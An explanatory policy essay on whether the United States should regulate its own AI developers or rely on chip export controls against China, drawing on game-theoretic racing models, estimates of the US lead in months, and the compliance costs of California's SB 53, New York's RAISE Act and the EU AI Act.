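# Racing for a lead in AI: rules at home, export controls on rivals, and the theft of model weights

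## The argument and the terms it uses

The AI race argument is the claim that a country must not slow its own developers of artificial intelligence, because a foreign rival would overtake them if it did. People make it mostly in the United States and mostly about China. A common reply is that the country can slow the rival instead, chiefly by refusing to sell it advanced computer chips, and can then use some caution at home. Both claims depend on how long a leading country can stay ahead, and on how easily a follower can copy or steal what the leader has built.

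Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls (government limits on selling listed goods, services or technology abroad) on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Trump administration still saw China as a rival but proposed a different remedy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls for removing regulatory barriers.

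### Compute, training and weights

An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, requires data centres full of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. It also requires chips, and more of them as more people use the model. Compute is the processing power that chips supply for training, inference and the experiments researchers run to find better methods.

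Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that Nvidia's H20 chip was no good for training but good for inference. He still wanted the United States to ban its sale to China, because training the newer "reasoning" models involves a lot of inference.

A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, points out that most Chinese companies do this with their best models. The large American companies mostly keep their weights secret.

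A lead here means the number of months by which a rival's best model trails the leader's in reaching the same capability. It covers only models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander distinguishes between compute, models and applications, and thinks China has its best chance in applications because it is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing. A country could build the better model while its rival makes more use of a weaker one in factories and drones.

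### The case against home rules

Home rules are the safety and security duties that a country places on its own AI developers. The argument against them has four premises:

1. A rival is close behind.
2. It matters who is ahead.
3. Home rules cost time.
4. Lost time loses the lead.

If all four hold, a country that regulates its developers gives its rival the advantage. The third and fourth premises are about quantities, but people who use the argument rarely give any figures. A rule that delays developers by a week does not erase a seven-month lead. The argument also rests on the assumptions that the rival will not slow down too and that speed at home is the only way to stay ahead.

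Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, made the argument early and bluntly. In a 2023 essay, he called Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest single risk. He also proposed that companies build AI aggressively without government interference, according to The Decoder's summary in *Will AI save the world?*. He has since remarked on how well the argument works in Washington, where his conversations about AI policy "go very differently" once China comes up, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

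David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", relies mainly on the first premise. In June 2026 he argued against an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the American drug agency, saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A year earlier he had drawn the same lesson from a gap of three to six months, according to Alper (2025), in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, so by his own figures the American lead had grown.

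People who accept the second premise disagree about what winning means. For some, it means reaching a decisive strategic advantage, a technological edge large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is close to this view. Sacks, as quoted by Transformer, has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Opposing rules at home while also favouring the sale of American chips abroad makes sense on Sacks's definition but not on Amodei's.

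### The case for a protected lead

Amodei accepts more of the race argument than one might expect from someone who wants safety legislation. To the objection that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, his answer in the ChinaTalk interview was that it is "absolutely correct". His way out is to hold the rival back. The counter-argument runs like this:

1. Controls on the rival add time to the lead.
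2. The leader can spend part of that time on safety and still be ahead at the end.
3. This works only if the lead does not leak away through smuggled or rented chips, copying or theft.

Amodei gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead on making systems safe. He acknowledged that the plan "may be futile". After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at low cost in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls mattered more than before, while many commentators concluded that they had failed.

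Alexander argues that selling China advanced chips would damage the United States' lead far more than the safety bills now under debate. He says the United States has about ten times China's compute, and he puts the cost of the bills at about 1% of the cost of training a model. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of domestic rules support the chip sales.

The third step covers two different kinds of loss. A rival that steals a model's weights gets a finished model at the leader's current level without paying to train it, so the lead in models can disappear in a day. But the leader still has its own copy and all of its chips, and can train a successor. The stolen model then becomes outdated unless the thief steals the next one or can improve the one it has. The thief also needs chips to run the model for many users.

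A rival gains little from chips on the day they arrive, but it can use them to make "model after model", as Amodei put it, until the hardware is obsolete. While chips are scarce, each one sold to China is also one that an American company cannot buy. Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres under American control, because the supplier can cut them off at once, though he added that the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

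### Objections to racing at all

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that there is a race, but asks whether deregulation at home would deliver the security its supporters promise. He thinks it would have to meet three conditions: a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first must add more security than hasty deployment removes. He rejects all three. Since rivals close performance gaps within months, he argues, a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

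Abiri and Sacks largely agree that the gap is short. Sacks concludes that every month is precious, while Abiri thinks the lead is not worth much sacrifice. Which of them is right depends on the second premise, which concerns the value of a few months' lead. Abiri's point is also a problem for Amodei's argument, because a lead that disappears cannot be held in reserve and used later for safety, and Abiri doubts that chip controls have made American leads last any longer.

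In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further and argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They define racing as refusing to slow oneself while trying to slow the rival. The protected lead shares only the second of these priorities. They also question whether a small lead brings dominance. If AI progress comes in many steps, a country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 and still have no decisive edge over one at step 29.

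They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. They give each country 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race; a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a shared race to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because of doubts about dominance. Racing is then no longer always better, since a country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way, but it is never worse, since against a racing rival it yields 1 instead of 0. The revised payoffs therefore support their conclusion only when combined with their further claim that a country's own restraint, backed by deterrence and agreements, makes the rival's restraint more likely. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.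 In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries.

### Who profits from which position

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell to China. According to Abiri, new export restrictions cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the company has lost its Chinese market because of the controls, and that selling more chips there would keep Chinese developers on American technology. A New York Times investigation cited by 80,000 Hours found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy; he says that ethics officials approved the arrangement. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing before release.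 The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million.

Anthropic, by contrast, stands to benefit from export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the company's main competitors are those who release strong models, with or without open weights, so controls that keep Chinese companies from building such models spare Anthropic some competition. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and supported two of the research organisations whose ideas and staff contributed to the Biden administration's controls. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to check each side's figures for the size of the lead and the burden of rules.

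### From a compute ratio to months

To compare a rule that costs time with a shipment that adds chips, one needs a common unit. Suppose that the compute behind the best models grows tenfold every 12 months in both countries, and that capability follows compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute then has what the leader had a year ago, and its best model matches the leader's best model of a year ago. With a hundredth, it is two such steps behind. In general:

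lead in months = (months per tenfold of compute) × log10(compute ratio)

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the rival's. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The lead in months is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio multiplied by 12 for the lower estimate or 24 for the upper one.

| Compute ratio | log10 of the ratio | Lead at 12 months per tenfold | Lead at 24 months per tenfold |
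|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 | 1.20 | 14.4 months | 28.9 months |
| 30 | 1.48 | 17.7 months | 35.5 months |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the rival's compute shortens the lead by the same amount, 3.6 months at the lower value, whether the ratio falls from 30 to 15 or from 4 to 2. The number of months per tenfold is the less certain input. 80,000 Hours puts the American compute advantage at about 16 times and reports an estimate that compute alone would leave China about 13 months behind. If the two figures belong together, they imply about 11 months per tenfold, slightly below Alexander's range. If compute grows more slowly, each tenfold increase takes longer and the same ratio gives a longer lead.

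The formula leaves out talent, data and methods. 80,000 Hours puts the measured gap at only about six and a half months, half of what compute alone would predict. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. The data a developer can use includes the answers of stronger models, so one that is behind can train its own models on them. Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, although Alexander thinks they spread between the countries too fast to favour either for long.

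The lead also depends on how each country's compute is divided among firms. If five American companies split a tenfold advantage equally and China gave all its compute to one company, each American company would have twice the compute of the Chinese one. At 12 months of lead per tenfold advantage, the American lead would be under four months instead of twelve. China has several competing developers, though, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool their chips.

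## Formal models of how a lead affects safety

A lead measured in months makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when a leader can do this without losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest such models, and later papers have extended it.

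In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

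### How careful the leader can be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's is higher by D. Armstrong and colleagues give the result for this case without the algebra, which takes four steps:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − D. Success is worth 1, so this is also its expected payoff.
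3. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses:

s = min(1, D/e)

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it, so it would gain nothing by winning that way. The table shows what happens when theft or export controls change the gap and the enmity.

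| Case | D | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft halves the gap | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Controls double the gap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Controls double the gap and raise enmity to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls widen the gap by a fifth and raise enmity by half | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60% |

As long as safety is below 1, it depends only on the ratio of D to e. Controls make the race safer if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. In the last row they raise enmity by the larger proportion, so the leader takes more risk than it did without them. How much real controls add to hostility is an empirical question.

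D measures the gap in capability on the same scale as safety, so a D of 1 means that the follower could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. To convert a lead in months into D, one divides it by the delay that full precautions would cause. 80,000 Hours reports a gap of six and a half months. If full precautions caused a delay of 13 months, D would be 0.5. If they caused a delay of less than six and a half months, D would be above 1 and the leader could adopt all of them at any level of enmity the model allows. Shortening the delay therefore has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Armstrong and his co-authors similarly recommend directing research towards approaches in which recklessness gains little.

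### More teams, and what they know

In the full model, chance assigns each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give the following results for an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2:

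| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams generally raise the risk in this model. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, and that lead shrinks on average as more teams enter. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

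The result about public capabilities exposes a weakness in the case for a protected lead, because the second-ranked team may be another American company. Armstrong and his co-authors give all teams the same enmity, but the four steps also work for each follower separately, and the lowest ratio of gap to enmity (D/e) then limits the leader's safety. Suppose that a Chinese rival trails by 0.3 with an enmity of 0.6, while a domestic competitor trails by 0.1 with an enmity of 0.2. Each limits the leader's safety to 0.5. Doubling the lead over the Chinese rival would not raise that limit, because the domestic competitor would be as close as before.

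According to the paper's abstract, danger grows as teams learn more about one another. The body of the paper supports only a weaker claim, that knowing nothing is always safest but public capabilities can be safer than private ones when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

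### When the stronger side can lose

The highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety and set the probability that state 1 wins at:

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

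The paper calls m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. If state 1 is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the stronger state becomes certain to win, and the paper proves that the leader's safety approaches min(1, D/e), as in the older model. The follower's safety approaches (1 − e) times that value. In the example with a gap of 0.3, the follower's safety approaches 0.2, the value at which it would draw level with the leader.

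More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety adds more to the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. A state that discovers it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk, but two states that discover they are close may both abandon precautions. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

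A lead therefore has less value if the leader doesn't know it has one. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its missile force to close a gap that did not exist. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

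The paper's example of the opposite case is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States gave its own programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. Each example is a single case chosen to illustrate one combination of gap and information. The examples show that the mechanism is plausible but don't test how often it operates.

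*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, presents a newer model that is less favourable to secrecy. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden. Emery-Xu and his co-authors treat restraint as a one-time choice by each side, but if restraint has to last, each firm needs some way to see whether the other is still holding back.

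Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the resulting model, the more the loser's precautions matter, the less safety each side provides and the greater the overall risk. This version fits AI better because developers that are behind also train and release powerful systems. An American company could use its whole lead for testing and still suffer from a disaster that a careless follower caused.

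### When a larger gap is more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), the political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a different conclusion about large leads. Their model has two states, each with a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in each of many periods. A state can wait, or it can deploy either the most powerful version of the technology it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

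In this model, a state that is behind also understands the technology less well, so anything it deploys is more dangerous. Suppose a follower at level 1 is certain to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Compared with waiting, deploying therefore adds 0.03 × e to the follower's expected payoff through the chance of winning and subtracts 0.11 × (1 − e) through the chance of disaster.

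- At an enmity of 0.9, the gain is 0.027 and the cost is 0.011, so the follower gambles.
- At an enmity of 0.6, the gain is 0.018 and the cost is 0.044, so it waits.

If the hostile follower caught up to level 2, it could deploy a version of similar power more safely. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, catching up cuts the risk of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap when the two sides are very hostile and the follower's inferior technology still has a fair chance of success. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits to deploy until it catches up, and a gap is safer.

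In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. The follower threatens to overtake, but in equilibrium the leader always wins, so only the leader's precautions affect safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower can try to overtake and sometimes succeeds. This assumption seems more realistic for AI, because Chinese companies release models while they are behind.

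On that view, chip controls reduce the risk if they leave a rival too weak to gamble. They may increase it if the rival stays hostile and still has a system worth gambling on. The effect of theft is just as uncertain. The authors briefly discuss a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. A hostile follower that catches up through theft may take fewer risks, but theft can also turn a follower too weak to compete into one strong enough to be reckless. A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to exploit it quickly. They offer these points as questions for further research.

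None of the three models includes theft as a possible move. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future work, though they cite an estimate that spying advanced the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. In their framework, a spy can make private capabilities public by reading a rival's test results, or close the gap by copying the rival's model. Theft in the table above refers only to copying.

A leader can also choose to close part of the gap. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap determines whether the pact prevents a race.

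Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above that level the follower waits, and above about 20% both become more cautious. A discovery that reduced the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but lead to many more deployments. They advise researchers to sometimes wait to share safety results until these reduce the risk substantially. A leader that uses its lead to make small safety improvements could end up in a more dangerous race.

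### Testing the prisoner's dilemma

The matrices in *Against racing to AGI* are simpler than any of these models. Each country either races or holds back, and the size of its lead isn't a variable. The table shows Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's three versions of the payoffs for one country; the other faces the same choice.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
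|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With catastrophic risks added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about dominance added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Several arguments support the cut from 2 to 1. Racing raises the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and preventive war, and better technical methods address only some of them. Laws and institutions also adapt slowly. The cut from 4 to 3 rests partly on the possibility that states steal models or sabotage the leader's work.

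The payoffs also determine how much a country's restraint must influence its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose the rival races with 90% probability if the country races, and with probability p if the country holds back. With the final payoffs, racing yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average and holding back yields 3 × (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is below 60%. With the supporters' payoffs, p would have to be below 27%.

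Adding the catastrophic risks alone raises this threshold from 27% to 57%, and the doubts about dominance add only three more points. On these numbers, the argument depends much more on how bad a shared race would be than on whether anyone could win it. The authors warn, however, that only the order of the payoffs matters and that readers should not rely much on the numbers. The order alone is not enough to work out how much influence a country needs over its rival.

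*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) keeps the original dilemma. It assumes that countries value relative capability above absolute safety, because they could be defeated by a rival now, while misaligned AI is a future danger. A country that pauses becomes less secure if its opponent continues, so both reduce safety to the minimum. This result follows from the assumption about what governments fear most, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. They think a catastrophe might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If that made both countries racing worse than one holding back alone, a country should hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

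The matrices don't include the protected lead that Amodei defends, and they assign the same payoffs to a country two years ahead as to one two weeks ahead. We can use them to challenge the claim that racing is always the best choice, but not to work out how long a lead must be to give a country time to be cautious.

### What the models cannot show

A team in these models cares only about who wins and whether a disaster happens. The models leave out shareholders who want revenue and ministries that disagree. The leader has no other use for its lead, so it always chooses the most safety that its lead allows, which is min(1, D/e). A real company could instead use the months of its lead to launch products or build the next model.

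Treating each country as one player causes a related problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another model of a race to AGI, with two identical players that represent the United States and China. The paper lists among its limitations that private companies and smaller states may be racing too.

The models also assume that the race ends. In *Racing to the Precipice* it ends with the first AI, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it ends with a single successful deployment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophic risks can return with every later generation of AI, long after the first AGI. A leader that used up its lead on one system would have none left for the next.

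The formula also omits risks that come from the rivalry itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) includes war among the dangers of racing, since a state that fears falling permanently behind may act early in a crisis. A larger D always helps the leader in the formula, but it could also give a rival more reason to attack. The paper mentions the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and replies that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force.

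Finally, the models assume that the tradeoff between safety and speed is fixed and known. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows how much speed it gives up for each step towards s = 1. Real AI developers don't know which precautions would be sufficient, or how long they would take. The tradeoff may also depend on the pace of the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower development would delay their work too. If they are right, a pause is more useful to a leader after it has such a model than before.

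## What safety rules cost a country's own laboratories

How much a safety law slows a developer depends on what the law requires. Laws that cover frontier models mostly require developers to test, document and report.

### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) summarises developers' duties: they must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The act also protects whistleblowers. It covers models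 trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a broader law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to move it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Their deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier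 AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. It imposes additional duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for the most capable models | Deadline for reporting incidents |
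|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025 | Technical documentation, a summary of training data, evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, risk assessments, whistleblower protection | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same framework and reports, plus filings with a new state office | 72 hours |

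None of the three requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. The direct charges are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. New York's large developers will share the running costs of the new office, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

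### Alexander's estimate

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander estimates that such duties add about 1% to the cost of training. His estimate starts from METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

1. He guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million.
2. Companies pay higher salaries than non-profits, so he raises the total to $25 million.
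3. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist when he wrote, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would then add a thousandth of the cost or less.
4. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would lie in complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%.
5. He thinks campaigners will next ask for outside audits and for chips that reveal their location, and he allows "maybe another 1%" for both.

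If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, a tenfold advantage in compute shrinks to about 9.8 times. The formula from the first section gives the time lost as the number of months that correspond to a tenfold difference in compute, multiplied by log10(1 + added cost).

| Added cost | Compute ratio, starting from 10 | Time lost at 12 months per tenfold | Time lost at 24 months per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
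| 0.1% | 9.99 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% | 9.90 | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 9.80 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.09 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 5.00 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Alexander considers the possibility that he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten and that ten such rules will follow. If each added 10% of the original cost, training would cost twice as much, as in the last row. The delay would use up more than half of the six-and-a-half-month gap that 80,000 Hours reports, or all of it on the slower assumption. So rules could in principle eliminate the United States' lead, but they would have to be about fifty times as expensive as the ones Alexander describes. For comparison, he fears that chip sales could cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 30 times to 1.7 times. By the same formula, that would set the United States back 15 to 30 months.

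The inputs are weak. Alexander guessed the two budgets and the price of GPT-6, and he assigns 1% to audits whose details he does not know. The tenfold correction in step 4 matters more than any earlier step, and it rests on what a few unnamed employees thought sounded right. The percentage also depends on how much a company spends on training, since $25 million is 0.1% of a $25 billion training run but 2.5% of a $1 billion one. The conversion to days assumes that each dollar spent on compliance would otherwise have bought compute, so it cannot measure delays such as waiting for a committee to meet.

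### Money, release dates and training time

A safety rule can cost a developer money, delay the release of a finished model, or interrupt training. People often express all three effects in days, but a day of one is not equivalent to a day of another.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and a rule delays its release by 30 days for testing. The chips that trained the model are still free on 1 March, so the developer can start training the next one at once, and its researchers can use the finished model in their own work. If they do, the next model will be ready on the same date as without the rule. Anyone who compares only released models will see the developer's lead shrink by 30 days, although the rule has not made the developer less capable.

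The developer still loses a month of sales during the hold, some of which would have paid for chips, and a month of feedback from users. If the engineers who run the tests would otherwise have been preparing the next model, that model will be late as well. A follower that learns from the leader's published outputs also has to wait, which offsets part of the loss.

A 30-day halt to training makes the model in progress finish a month late. If the next model needs the same chips, it starts a month late too, and so do the models after it. The developer may recover some of the time, because data centre construction continues and researchers can still plan or run small experiments, but the loss in capability can approach 30 days of progress. Complying with California's and New York's laws mainly takes money and staff time. A law that required a licence before release could delay releases, but only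 a rule that stopped training would directly reduce training time.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services, and regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed it, according to Abiri. That is nearly as long as the present gap between American and Chinese models. The delay did not necessarily put Baidu six months behind in capability, since the company could keep training. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies had standard documents to submit. The case shows that Chinese developers face rules too, and that a new approval system can be slow at first.

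### The case against the rules

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in his newsletter Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. He argues that the cost of testers can't be separated from their effect on everyone else, which he calls "coordination friction". Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that.

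California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. Lawyers therefore have a reason to review changes in how researchers test and handle models, even changes that take only an afternoon to make.

Friction that slows researchers would do damage that builds up each year, unlike the rise in costs in Alexander's calculation. A permanent 2% rise in costs lowers the compute ratio once, which shortens the lead by three to six days and no further. If researchers instead work 2% more slowly, the country loses about a week every year. At 10%, it loses five weeks a year, or about six months over five years.

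Krishnan does not measure the friction, though. He offers no evidence that Facebook would move faster with fewer lawyers, and he acknowledges that the company presumably employs them to prevent expensive mistakes. He also suspects, from personal impressions, that the young researchers laboratories compete to hire would dislike more compliance work. A reader who commented on the essay, also relying on personal impressions, said that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted AI built with care and that many had moved to Anthropic.

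His other objections concern the future more than the present bills. He argues that regulation works like a ratchet, and that the rules for finance after 2008, for aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all began as sensible guardrails and then kept growing. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). But the two frontier laws became less strict before they were final. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53, and Hochul had the RAISE Act narrowed. Two bills in two years are too few to tell whether the rules will keep growing after they come into force.

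Krishnan also doubts Alexander's assumption that China will be content to follow and concentrate on applications. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often redirected large amounts of capital to technologies it judged strategic. If it did the same for AI, a few weeks at the frontier could matter more than they do now.

### Rules for the users of AI, and the patchwork of states

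Some of the heaviest burdens fall on firms that never train a frontier model. As Alexander describes it, the Colorado AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions about people to assess every year whether their systems discriminate. They also had to notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander is as critical of this law as any opponent of regulation. He argues that a fixed testing bill hardly matters to a company worth a trillion dollars, but paperwork and legal risk can deter a small business from adopting AI at all. He thinks China's best chance lies in applications, so a rule like this could hurt the United States where it is weakest, and the harm would not appear in a comparison of the two countries' models.

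States also regulate different things. Krishnan lists a Washington bill on digital likenesses, a California law on disclosing training data, a Utah measure that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI, and Colorado's rules on discrimination. A company that operates nationally has to work out its duties under each.

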